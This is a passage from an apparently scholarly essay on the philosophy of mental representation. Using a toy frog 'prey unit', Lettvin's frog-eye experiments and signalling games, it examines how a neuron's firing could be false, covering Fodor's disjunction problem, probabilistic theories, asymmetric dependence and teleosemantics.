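### The disjunction problem

*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor 1984) showed why the obvious remedy doesn't work as it stands. The remedy is to say that the firing means *fly* because flies usually cause it, and that a firing caused by something else is false. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was broadly sympathetic to Dretske's approach, and his objection is known as the disjunction problem.

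Suppose the content of a firing is whatever it correlates with best. Because flies cause some firings and pellets cause others, firing correlates better with "fly or pellet" than with flies alone, so it means that there is a fly or a pellet. A firing caused by a pellet is therefore true. If a shadow also sets the unit off, the content becomes "fly or pellet or shadow", and that firing is true as well. Each apparent mistake adds another item to the content. In the example at θ = 3, a fly is present in 67% of firings, but something that sets off the unit is present in all of them.

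A firing can be false only if its truth condition can fail while the firing still occurs. Any theory that bases content on causes alone counts everything that can make the neuron fire as part of what the firing means. Fodor objects that nothing then remains to distinguish truth from falsity. Dretske would not dispute this about information itself, since he says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. He wanted information to be the raw material for belief, and he accepted that something would have to be added to it.

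One could also accept the disjunction as the content, but then the theory could not explain false belief, which is one of the main things a theory of content is meant to explain. For example, the frog would make no mistake in snapping at a pellet, even if it kept doing so until it starved.

The problem also arises without error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may make someone think of a dog. The person hasn't mistaken the question for a dog, but a causal theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about questions.

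### Ranking the candidates by probability

Some philosophers respond by giving up the requirement of certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, says that requiring a probability of 1 is a mistake, but one that need not ruin the project. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that if a belief only has to correlate positively with its content, the belief can obviously occur when that content is false. The prey unit's firing correlates positively with flies, so firing without a fly present could be false. But it also correlates positively with moving leaves and with "fly or leaf", and anyone who holds a correlational theory must either choose among these contents or accept them all.

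In Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information, even if something else caused it on a particular occasion. In the simplest case, this means comparing how many times more probable a firing makes each candidate. Chris Eliasmith also relies on statistical dependence, but according to *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, he considers both the probability of the stimulus given the response and the probability of the response given the stimulus. Brian Skyrms treats all the changes in probability together as a signal's content.

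Suppose a big leaf is moving in view, with no fly, in 250 of the 1,000 moments, and that at θ = 2 the unit fires in 200 of those 250. Other things cause the remaining 70 firings without a fly.

| Candidate content | Probability of firing, given the candidate | Probability of the candidate, given firing | Times more probable than without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 99% | 27% | 2.68 |
| Moving leaf | 80% | 54% | 2.17 |
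| Fly or moving leaf | 85% | 81% | 2.32 |
| At least two detectors active | 100% | 100% | 2.71 |

Moving leaves are the most common cause of firing, but firing raises the probability of a fly by a larger factor than that of a moving leaf. It doesn't raise the probability of "fly or moving leaf" by a larger factor either, because the probability of firing given the disjunction is an average of 99% for a fly and 80% for a leaf, weighted by how often each occurs, and so can't exceed 99%. On this measure, the firing can therefore mean *fly* even though nearly three quarters of firings are false. Usher argues on similar grounds in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that a theory can account for misrepresentation without appealing to biological functions.

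The bottom row undermines this success, because the state of the detectors beats the fly in every column, including both directions that Eliasmith considers. This is the distality problem, the problem of explaining why a mental state is about a distant object and not some event on the way from the object to the brain. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober argue that a theory must solve the disjunction and distality problems together, which they call the hard problem. They test eight basic probabilistic theories and 240 hybrids of them against it.

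Usher can reply that only classes of objects are candidates, which excludes detectors. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory similarly restricts the candidates to natural kinds, such as biological species and chemical substances. The statistics alone favour detectors. Such restrictions may still give the right answer, but they do so by excluding detectors in advance.

### Dretske's learning period

Dretske himself allowed for error by distinguishing what happens during learning from what happens afterwards. A teacher shows a child examples of birds and other things, and corrects the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that something is a bird. This structure then has the role of carrying that information. Dretske compares it to a patch of blue ink on a map, which means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry information about where water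 is. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has failed in its role, and the child has a false belief.

A trainer would adjust the prey unit's weights while only flies were around to set it off, and then stop. If a pellet set the unit off after that, the firing would be false.

Fodor objects that learning has no clear end after which a symbol is used in earnest, so its end is too vague to separate truth from falsity. The proposal also fails to explain how innate states could be false. But his main objection is that the proposal doesn't solve the disjunction problem even if learning ends at a definite moment. If a pellet had appeared during training, it would have set off the unit then too. Training therefore connected the unit to flies *or pellets*, even though no pellets were presented.

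A threshold unit's output depends only on its inputs, weights and threshold. A pellet that activates all three detectors provides the same inputs as a fly, so any weights and threshold that make the unit fire for one make it fire for the other, regardless of the date.

Fodor rejects the reply that the trainer would have corrected the unit for firing at a pellet, because the trainer's intentions would then determine the content, and the theory was supposed to explain content without relying on states that already have it. Correction also couldn't teach this unit to fire for the fly but not the pellet, since it has no input on which they differ. A trainer who penalized every firing at a pellet would eventually stop the unit from firing at flies as well. A pellet's bad taste might correct the unit without a trainer, but the consequences of firing would then help to determine its content, as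 they do in theories based on learned functions.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and later refined, rests on the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses but not the other way round. Foxes sometimes cause people to think *dog*, but only because dogs do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates the theory in three conditions. A mental symbol means X if:

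1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol to occur.
2. Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because Xs do, and Xs would still cause it if the other thing did not.
3. This dependence holds at a given time, and is not merely a fact about how the connections arose.

The third condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean *food*. Once the dog has learned to respond to the bell, though, the bell can still make it salivate for a while without the food.

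To apply the theory to the prey unit, we ask whether pellets would still set it off if flies didn't. That depends on why flies stopped setting it off. If all flies became large, pale and sluggish, pellets would still set off the unit. If someone cut the connections from the detectors, neither pellets nor flies would. Neither case is a reason to think that the effect of pellets depends on the effect of flies. Both effects depend on the detectors, and active detectors would still fire the unit if flies looked different. So asymmetric dependence gives the firing a content about the detectors, just as the probabilities did.

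Fodor discussed this difficulty himself. A dog causes a thought of dogs by way of a pattern on the retina, and the thought seems to depend more directly on the pattern than on the dog. It may not help that many different patterns lead to the same thought, so that no particular one is essential. There may then be no single law on which all the others depend, and in that case the theory assigns the thought no content.

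Electrodes are even more of a problem for single cells. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a well-placed electrode could trigger the brain event that is supposed to mean *dog*, and that its power to do so doesn't depend on dogs. Likewise, an electrode in the prey unit would make it fire even in a world with no flies and no active detectors, so the second condition fails for both.

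The theory is more plausible for people than for the prey unit. Someone who calls a fox a dog will usually withdraw the word after a closer look, so it is natural to say that the mistake depends on the word's connection with dogs. But people do this because they already take the word to mean *dog*. If that is why the dependence holds, the dependence can't explain where the word's meaning comes from.

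### Paramecia and properties that figure in no law

Indication is also extremely common, which raises the question of where representation stops. *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* describes an objection Fodor faced in 1986, that without a principled way to tell which organisms have representations, there would be no good reason to deny that paper clips have them. Fodor wanted to draw the line above paramecia, single-celled organisms that steer by such things as chemicals in the water.

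Fodor's test concerns the properties a system can respond to. He calls properties that figure in laws of nature, such as temperature and the intensity of light, nomic. Being an heirloom is nonnomic, since no law of physics or physiology mentions heirlooms, yet a person can pick out the heirlooms in a room full of furniture. Fodor argued that a paramecium responds only to nomic properties, and that responding selectively to a nonnomic one requires representing things as having it. The person has to infer that a clock is an heirloom from its visible features, which do figure in laws.

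It isn't obvious whether the prey unit responds to a nonnomic property. At θ = 2, it fires for a pale fly, a small dark pebble and a big dark leaf moving in the wind. The fly isn't dark, the pebble isn't moving and the leaf isn't small, so no property that the detectors respond to is common to all three, and no law of nature groups them together apart from the way this unit works. The unit therefore seems to respond to a nonnomic property. Dretske similarly thinks that cognition begins when a system discards the differences between inputs and responds to what they have in common. The prey unit discards information about which two detectors were active. But if this is enough, the test excludes very little, because an alarm that goes off for either smoke or a broken window would also pass.

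Fodor could answer that the unit's response consists entirely of lawful steps. Each detector responds to a nomic property, and the unit fires when enough of them are active. But a critic can reply that the person's response to the heirloom also goes through light, eyes and nerve cells, each of which responds lawfully to the step before. Fodor's answer therefore seems to disqualify the person as well as the prey unit.

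Fodor's remaining claim is that the person makes an inference. The prey unit's sum might count as an inference from "small", "dark" and "moving" to "fly", but only if the detectors' signals already have those contents. So we would have to know that the system has representations before we could tell whether it passes the test, which was meant to settle that question. The test therefore neither shows that a threshold unit represents nor gives a good reason to deny it.

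### Thermometers, coins and tree rings

If indication is enough for representation, thermometers and tree stumps represent things too. Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem this is, and Dretske largely accepts the consequence. He argues that information already has some of the intentionality of thought, because a signal can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, even if every sphere around happens to be plastic. In his view, voltmeters and radios have this degree of intentionality, and people have a higher degree. If a law guaranteed that all spheres were plastic, no signal could carry the first piece of information without the second, but a person could still believe that something is a sphere without believing that it is plastic.

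Chalmers also accepts simple cases, describing a thermostat's states as generalized propositional attitudes. He introduces this category partly to avoid having to decide whether a system has a mind.

Fodor thinks that a thermometer, unlike a tree ring, can be wrong, because its purpose is to measure the temperature. Air pressure can also affect the height of a column of mercury, and the same column could serve as a pressure gauge, so its physics doesn't settle what the reading represents. He contrasts the thermometer with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies slightly with both the air temperature and his body temperature. If either temperature stays constant, the diameter varies with the other. Fodor sees no grounds for saying that the coin represents one of these temperatures and that the other merely interferes.

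Tree rings are a harder case because it seems natural to say that twelve rings mean twelve years. Dennis Stampe, another early defender of causal theories, suggested that rings represent a tree's age because a tree adds one ring a year under normal conditions. On his view, if wood-boring insects left extra rings, the rings would misrepresent the tree's age. Fodor replies that the insects' marks may not be rings at all, just as marks that the wind leaves in sand may look like a sentence without being one. Even if they are rings, he argues, what rings represent under normal conditions doesn't tell us what they represent under abnormal ones, and they might equally well represent the insects' activity. He concludes that tree rings represent age only because observers are interested in it.

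The comparison with thermometers and tree rings counts against using information alone to explain why a firing can be false. It doesn't count against saying that neurons carry information, since tree rings plainly carry it too. As far as its correlations go, the prey unit is in the same position as Fodor's coin. Its firing varies with the flies in a pond without pellets, and with the pellets in a pond without flies. Neither correlation makes the pellets a source of error. We are inclined to call them one because the animal can live on flies but not on pellets, which is a fact about what the unit is good for.

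## How a neuron's firing could be false

According to teleosemantics, the content of a state depends on the function of that state or of whatever uses it. We say that a stopped heart has failed, but not that a stone has, because only the heart has the function of pumping blood. If the prey unit has a function in the same way, its firing at a pellet might also be a failure.

### Functions without intentions

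A theory of this kind can't explain functions by anyone's purposes, because purposes already have content. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if X results in Z and is there because it results in Z. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright later conceded. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current stops him from letting go. His grip conducts electricity and continues because it does, but conducting electricity isn't its function.

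Most teleosemantic theorists instead tie functions to selection. Karen Neander (1991) defines a part's function as, roughly, whatever earlier parts of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. By this definition, the heart's function is to pump blood. Ancestral hearts also made a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals leave descendants.

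A part's function depends on what earlier parts of its kind did, so a part can have a function it cannot perform, as a diseased heart may. Ruth Millikan stresses this in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). A working part can also fail, as a healthy heart does if a surgeon clamps the vessels leading into it. The prey unit's firing at a pellet is more like the clamped heart's failure than the diseased heart's, since nothing in the unit is broken.

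Something can fail to perform its function without misrepresenting anything, as a stopped heart does. Teleosemantic theorists therefore need to identify a kind of function whose failure makes a signal false. They disagree about whether to look at how the animal produces the signal or at how it uses it.

### Selection for indicating

Fred Dretske revised his theory of information in a 1986 essay, *Misrepresentation*, and a 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, to say that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Feser (2010) illustrates the idea with a doorbell that rings because of a fault. We still take the ringing to mean that someone is pressing the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that.

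People gave the doorbell its function, so Dretske looked for an example in nature. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the magnets steer the bacteria downwards, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to them. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. Dretske noticed that whether this is an error depends on how one describes the magnets' function. They have misrepresented where the oxygen-free water is if their function is to indicate that, but they have made no error if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both functions, because the ancestral bacteria found oxygen-free water by following the field.

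Dretske responded in 1986 by requiring that an animal be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. No fixed list of nearer signs would then cover everything that could trigger the state. Under this requirement, innate states have no definite content. He seems to have dropped the general requirement by 1988, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), but he still held that a state's content can explain behaviour only if the animal has learned to use that state.

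Dretske's strict notion of indication is also a problem, because it implies that a unit that sometimes fires at pellets never indicates flies. Selection therefore can't have favoured the ancestors' prey units for indicating flies. Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, though the way it fails points towards a better theory.

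Neander replaced indication with causation. On her theory, a sensory system has the function of producing certain states in response to certain things, and each state represents the thing that is supposed to cause it. For a system to have this function, past systems need only have responded to those causes in a way that selection favoured.

### Selection of the mechanism that uses the signal

Millikan begins at the other end, with the mechanism that responds to the signal. In her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* and her 1989 article *Biosemantics*, she gives what amounts to a procedure for finding a signal's content. Applied to the prey unit, it goes like this:

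1. Identify the function of the mechanism that snaps the tongue. It is to get food into the animal.
2. Consider the past occasions on which such mechanisms got food, and so helped to preserve mechanisms of that type.
3. Ask what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for the snap to succeed in the usual way. The answer is food, within reach of the tongue, at the time of the signal.

The firing therefore means that there is frog food here now. The place and time of the firing supply "here" and "now", so the content can be true or false. A firing at a pellet is false, even if most firings are at pellets. The neuron only needs to have fired at food often enough for snapping to benefit the frog overall.

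Past snaps needed oxygen and gravity as well as food, but we don't want the firing to mean that oxygen is present. Several of Millikan's interpreters reply that only conditions specific to the signal count, and oxygen is present whether or not the unit fires. A harder case is an infected fly, or a fly with a crow beside it. Snapping at either could kill the frog, so perhaps the firing means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the visual system can't have the function of producing signals that correspond to anything so specific, since no information about infection reaches the eye. This seems reasonable, but it makes the signal's content depend partly on how the animal produces it, which her original procedure did not obviously do.

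### What excites a frog's optic nerve

The frog became the standard example in this debate largely because of an experiment by Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts (1959), reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve, which carry the output of cells in the retina. Earlier physiologists had tested such cells with small spots of light. Lettvin's group also wanted to test them with things a frog would eat and things it would flee from.

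The experimenters opened a small flap of bone behind the frog's eye, or over its brain, and inserted a fine metal electrode. The frog lay still on a cork platform under a moist cloth, facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. The experimenters attached objects to small magnets on the inner surface and moved them with a larger magnet on the outside. They found four main classes of fibre, all of which responded much the same in bright and dim light.

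| Class of fibre | What excites it |
|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background, that enters the field and may then stop |
| Convexity detectors | A small dark object with a curved or cornered outline, moving against its background |
| Moving-edge detectors | Any distinct edge, but only while it moves |
| Dimming detectors | A fall in brightness over a wide area |

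Philosophers took an interest in the convexity detectors. Each of these fibres responded to objects up to about 3 degrees across (a degree is roughly twice the apparent width of the moon). It kept firing if the object stopped inside its field, but a tenth of a second of darkness ended the firing, which did not resume. A dark square 8 degrees wide produced a strong response if it entered the field corner first but none if it entered edge first. The fibre responded more strongly to jerky movement than to smooth movement, and hardly at all to objects lighter than the background.

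In one demonstration, Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the fibre stayed silent. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre responded well. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the fibre was silent again. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

However, the object on the photograph was the size of a fly but wasn't one. If the fibre's firing means that there is a bug, then the firing was false in the demonstration that made the name tempting. The experiment shows what excites the fibres, but working out what the firing means requires a further principle about content. The experiment also doesn't show that these fibres cause a frog to snap, because the frogs were lying still under a cloth. The evidence about behaviour comes from frogs that could move freely,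 which leap at any object of the right size that moves like an insect or a worm, and starve when the food around them doesn't move.

The fibres are also less like threshold units than the philosophical discussion suggests. A convexity detector fires faster for a more sharply curved outline, and Lettvin and colleagues describe each fibre as measuring how much of a certain quality a stimulus has. A fibre is therefore more like a gauge than like something that asserts a proposition.

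### Toads and moving bars

The German neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied behaviour and nerve cells together in toads. He put a toad in a glass cylinder, moved a small cardboard bar around it, and counted how often the toad turned to follow the bar. The toad turned often when the bar moved lengthwise, as a worm does, and very rarely when the same bar moved crosswise, an arrangement Ewert called the anti-worm. Cells called T5.2, in the optic tectum (the main visual area of the toad's midbrain), fired much more strongly for the worm arrangement than for the anti-worm.

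The toad's cells respond to a shape combined with a direction of movement. "Something small, dark and moving" doesn't quite describe what they respond to, because the two stimuli have the same size, darkness and speed. Nor do the cells respond to worms as such, since the bar was cardboard.

Toads with damage to a region in front of the tectum snapped at the anti-worm too, and at large objects that would normally frighten them. Ewert inferred that this region inhibits the T5.2 cells. A threshold unit can imitate this arrangement with a weight of 1 from a movement detector, a weight of −1 from a detector for anything that extends far across its direction of movement, and a threshold of 1. The unit fires for the worm but not for the anti-worm. Cutting the inhibitory connection makes it fire for both.

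### Fly, food, or small dark thing

Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that natural selection can't determine content. Suppose every fly in a frog's pond is a small, dark, moving thing, and nothing else there is. Snapping at flies then helps the frog exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and if its content depends on which description we choose, the content isn't a natural fact.

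Neander and Millikan give different answers. Selection favoured the frog's detector because it responded to small, dark, moving things and so let the frog catch and eat them, which helped it survive and breed. Both philosophers accept this history. Neander thinks the detector represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system responds to those features. It can't have had the function of responding to food value, since no frog's eye was ever sensitive to that. Millikan thinks the detector represents food, because the tongue-snapping mechanism does its job only if the thing is food.

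Others have proposed compromises. For Nicholas Agar, the content includes everything that explains the selection, so the firing means that there is small, dark, moving frog food. Manolo Martínez takes the content to be the natural kind that accounts for these properties occurring together, which gives something like "fly". Karl Bergman accepts that the frog's content is indeterminate, and thinks this explains why philosophers can't agree on it. The proposals differ over when a firing is true:

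| Proposal | Content | Fired by an inedible dark pellet | Fired by an edible dark beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving is here | True | True |
| Millikan | Frog food is here | False | True |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food is here | False | True |
| Martínez | A fly is here | False | False |
| Bergman | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Probably true |

On Neander's answer, responding to the pellet is not a mistake, which may seem to give up what the theory was meant to explain. She can reply that there are still mistakes, but fewer. When a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, its visual system is producing the prey signal in response to something large. In the simplified toad unit, firing at the anti-worm after the inhibitory connection has been cut would be false for the same reason.

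Neander also argues that scientists need the contents she proposes. Physiologists explain how a toad detects prey by describing cells that respond to worm-like configurations, and on mainstream theories of vision, an animal represents the surface features of things before any deeper properties. But Millikan agrees that the cells respond to configurations and not to food. To conclude that they *represent* configurations, Neander needs the disputed premise that a sensory signal can represent only what can cause it.

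Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about the kimu, a species of colour-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in B, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, B therefore means that there are no snorf here. Yet a kimu with the mutation might never have seen a snorf, and would happily walk up to a red flag planted in the middle of a pack of them. Pietroski thinks it obvious that B means *red*. Millikan accepts the consequence, and asks how else a tortoise could represent something as food, since it can't see that something is nutritious.

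The example seems to me to count against determining a signal's content from its benefits alone, at least for perception. I am less sure that it counts against Millikan's account of the prey unit, where the signal's only effect is to start a movement that benefits the animal only if it gets food.

 

### The shadow on the retina

Even if the firing is about something small and dark, that thing could be a fly in the air or the patch of shade that the fly casts on the retina. Lettvin's group measured their objects in degrees, which suits a fibre that responds only to the image. A fly 6 millimetres long covers about 1 degree at a distance of 34 centimetres, and so does a bird 6 centimetres long at 3.4 metres. Their images on the retina are the same size, so the fibre can't distinguish them. As with the bacteria, the animal detects the more distant thing, here the fly, by detecting the nearer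 one, the shade, and selection favoured detecting both.

Millikan's theory deals with this easily. The snapping mechanism can feed the frog only if the signal corresponds to food, so the signal represents food and not a shadow on the retina. Neander has to add a condition. Selection favoured responding to the retinal image as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the signal represents the object. If a speck drifting inside the frog's eye casts a small dark moving shadow on the retina and the prey unit fires, the firing is false on both theories, even though the detectors are working perfectly.

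Some critics doubt that Neander's extra condition is consistent with the rest of her theory. Peter Schulte defends its consistency but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some cases. His own account instead gives a central role to perceptual constancies. An animal with size constancy responds in the same way to a fly at different distances, although the retinal image changes, so its response follows the fly more closely than it follows any one image. Lance Balthazar, in a forthcoming paper listed on PhilArchive, argues that colour constancy raises difficulties for Schulte's version. The prey unit has no constancy mechanism of its own, so any constancy in its response must come from the detectors that feed it.

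### A unit with trained weights

Functions can also come from learning. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), bases content on what he calls task functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires a system to produce some outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival must have stabilised that outcome. He also allows a designer's intentions to supply the function. Something inside the system must also bear a useful relation to the world, such as a correlation.

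An artificial prey unit might have a fixed threshold of 2 and weights of 1, 1 and 0 for "small", "dark" and "moving". A machine alternately shows it motionless dark pebbles and moving dark flies, and after each one a chemical sensor tests whether the object was food. If the unit fired but the object was not food, the machine subtracts 1 from each active input's weight. If the unit stayed silent but the object was food, the machine adds 1 to each active input's weight.

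| Object | Sum | Unit | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | 2 | fires (wrong) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fly | 0 | silent (wrong) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Pebble | 2 | fires (wrong) | 0, 0, 1 |
| Fly | 1 | silent (wrong) | 1, 1, 2 |
| Pebble | 2 | fires (wrong) | 0, 0, 2 |
| Fly | 2 | fires (right) | 0, 0, 2 |
| Pebble | 0 | silent (right) | 0, 0, 2 |

After five mistakes the unit makes no more, so training stops changing it. It now fires whenever anything moves, even a leaf blowing past. The theories differ on what the firing at the leaf means, just as they do for the frog. The weights settled where they did because firing coincided with food, so on an account like Shea's or Millikan's the firing means that there is food, and it is false. On an account like Neander's, it means that something is moving, and it is true.

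This also partly answers Fodor's complaint that a pellet would have set off a trained unit during its training. It would have, but firing at pellets isn't what made the weights settle. Fodor also complains that the content would then come from the trainer's mind, which Shea can accept for artificial systems. In an animal, hunger can replace the sensor.

Shea's robustness requirement has the odd consequence that the original prey unit may qualify as representing something at θ = 2 but not at θ = 3, where it is more discriminating. By his standard, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't do so robustly, but one that also closes them when the light changes just barely does. Three different pairs of detectors can trigger the snap at θ = 2, but only one pattern can at θ = 3. The consequence doesn't follow if different flies seen from different angles count as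 different inputs.

All these theories explain content by past evolution or training. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that such theories face a persistent tension between giving states definite contents and leaving room for error. For example, the more closely we fit the trained unit's content to what it learned to distinguish, the fewer mistakes it can make. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a related difficulty. Perhaps nothing is really coloured, in which case our experiences of colour have always been false. Theories like Millikan's have trouble allowing for this, because they define a signal's content by the occasions when it was true.

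### An accidental duplicate

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that a chance collision of particles produced an exact physical copy of him, now known as Swampman. Swampman would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the standard teleosemantic theories nothing in him has a function, and he has no beliefs. If a froglike animal formed the same way, its prey unit would fire at a pellet and it would shoot out its tongue, but on these theories the firing would be neither true nor false.

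Many people find this hard to believe. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. People in 1700 might have thought that there could be water without H₂O, and they would have been wrong, because water is H₂O. In the same way, having a history may be part of what representation is, even though we don't notice this when we imagine Swampman. David Papineau replies that the theory is about what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature can't refute it. Schulte objects that a theory meant to reduce representation to something else can't allow even the possibility of representation without that other thing.

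Another response is to define function without reference to history. On Bence Nanay's theory, a part has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so the duplicate's prey unit has the same function as the original's from the start. Critics doubt that Nanay is describing real functions. Shea's theory is a middle position. On his view, contributing to a system's own survival can stabilise an outcome, so the duplicate's first snap would have no function, but its later ones might after it had lived on flies for a while.

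The standard view seems less strange when the trained unit is copied. If someone copies the weights 0, 0 and 2 into a second machine, that machine has them because of the training, so it inherits a history. The view seems stranger if a random number generator happens to produce the same weights in a third machine. On this view, that unit's firing at a leaf is not an error because the unit has no such history, yet an engineer who examined the second and third machines could find no difference between them.

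### Success and accuracy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge objects that biological functions concern success, whereas representation concerns accuracy. Selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, and a false signal may do that as well as a true one.

A unit can do what is best for the animal even if most of its firings occur without a fly. In the earlier example, lowering θ from 3 to 2 brought 9 more firings with a fly present and 225 more without one over 1,000 moments. If every snap at a fly catches it, selection will favour the lower threshold whenever a fly is worth more than 25 wasted snaps. If a false firing is just a unit's failure to do what selection favoured, then none of this unit's firings without a fly is false.

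Millikan avoids that equation by taking the content to be the condition that explains why the snaps succeeded when they did. A firing is false if that condition is absent, even if it was sensible to fire. This answers the arithmetical part of the objection, but Burge's deeper complaint is that calling this condition a truth condition adds nothing to the biological explanation. We can already say that the unit fires at small moving things, that some of them are food, and that frogs with such units leave more descendants.

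Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations, and Shea's implies that many plants and bacteria do. Burge objects that talk of representation explains nothing about such organisms. Marc Artiga defends the liberal view and argues that Burge begs the question against it. Schulte accepts Burge's suggestion that representation begins with perceptual constancies, and adds constancies to teleosemantics as a further requirement. This would answer Burge's objection, but a bare threshold unit with three simple detectors would no longer count as representing anything.

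### Circuits and single cells

Selection acts on whole animals, and in the frog it favoured a system for catching prey. One might therefore doubt that any single cell has a function that could make its firing false. The frog's optic nerve contains about half a million fibres, and the areas they respond to overlap greatly, so losing one would hardly affect the frog's chances of survival.

This doesn't show that single cells have no functions. Neander's definition concerns what parts of a given *type* did, so a cell can have a function even if it matters little by itself. Contracting is plainly the function of a heart muscle cell, though no single one matters much. The classes of fibre in the frog's eye seem to be inherited types. When Lettvin and colleagues cut the optic nerve and let it grow back, the four classes returned to their four separate layers in the brain. *Biological Mistake Theory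 and the Question of Function* (2024) allows for mistakes below the level of the organism, such as antibodies responding to the wrong molecules. Justin Garson has argued that the brain selects among its own connections, keeping some and losing others, which could give functions to parts of a single brain.

But a cell may have a much more limited function than its circuit. If a toad turns only when many T5.2 cells fire together, each cell's function may be to add to the total, and one cell firing alone at a speck of dust is not necessarily a false report of a worm. The prey unit avoids this difficulty only because, in the example, it alone controls the tongue.

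## What the receivers of the signal contribute

Active detectors make the prey unit fire, and its firing makes the tongue snap. One can describe this sequence entirely in terms of causes, without calling any step a message. A lookout's shout is also part of a chain of causes, but it informs the crew, whereas a falling domino doesn't inform the next one. Part of the difference seems to lie in what the crew can do with the shout. Some philosophers therefore study a signal together with its receiver, the mechanism that responds to it.

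### How a signalling convention arises

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model of signalling in his 1969 book *Convention*. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, note that Lewis began with simple cases such as Paul Revere's lanterns, where one lantern meant that British troops were coming by land and two meant by sea. In Lewis's game, a sender observes the world but can only send signals, and a receiver can act but observes only the signals. Each player's payoff depends on the act and the state of the world. Lewis's players were rational and knew each other's aims. Brian Skyrms replaced their choices with natural selection or trial-and-error learning, so the players could be as simple as cells.

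In a version for the prey unit, the two states are "fly" and "no fly", the two signals are firing and silence, and the two acts are snapping and staying still. The players succeed if the tongue snaps when there is a fly or stays still when there isn't. If flies are present half the time, each pair of rules succeeds this often:

| Sender's rule | Snap on firing | Snap on silence | Always snap | Never snap |
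|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire only for a fly | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Fire only when there is no fly | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always fire | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Never fire | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two of the sixteen pairs always succeed. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, point out that these are the game's only strict Nash equilibria, meaning either player would do worse if it alone changed its rule. Since the two pairs work equally well, the choice between them is a matter of convention.

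A simple kind of learning can establish a convention without anyone choosing it. For each state, the sender has an urn with one ball marked "fire" and one marked "silent". For each signal, the receiver has an urn with one ball marked "snap" and one marked "stay". The players draw at random, take the actions marked on the balls and put them back. After each success, both add another ball of the kind they drew.

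Suppose the first success is a snap at a fly after the sender fires. The sender will now fire for a fly with probability 2/3, and the receiver will snap on firing with probability 2/3. When there is no fly, the sender still fires half the time. But the receiver now stays still after a third of firings and half of silences, so success without a fly will reinforce silence more often than firing. One chance success has moved both sender and receiver towards a convention in which firing signals a fly, and later successes tend to move them further. If the sender had been silent before that snap, they would have moved towards the opposite convention.

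Signalling is harder to establish when one state is much more common than the other. If flies are present in 10% of moments, a receiver that never snaps succeeds 90% of the time, whatever the sender does. According to Shea and colleagues, simulated populations in such conditions often end up with a sender that sends the same signal in every state and a receiver that ignores it. With the error rates assumed earlier for the prey unit, a receiver that snaps whenever the unit fires succeeds in 945 of 1,000 moments at θ = 3, but in only 729 at θ = 2, which is fewer than if it never snapped. At θ = 2, the receiver should therefore ignore the unit unless a caught fly is worth more than about 2.7 wasted snaps.

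### Skyrms's measure

Skyrms measures a signal's content by how much the signal changes the probability of each state. The entry for a state is

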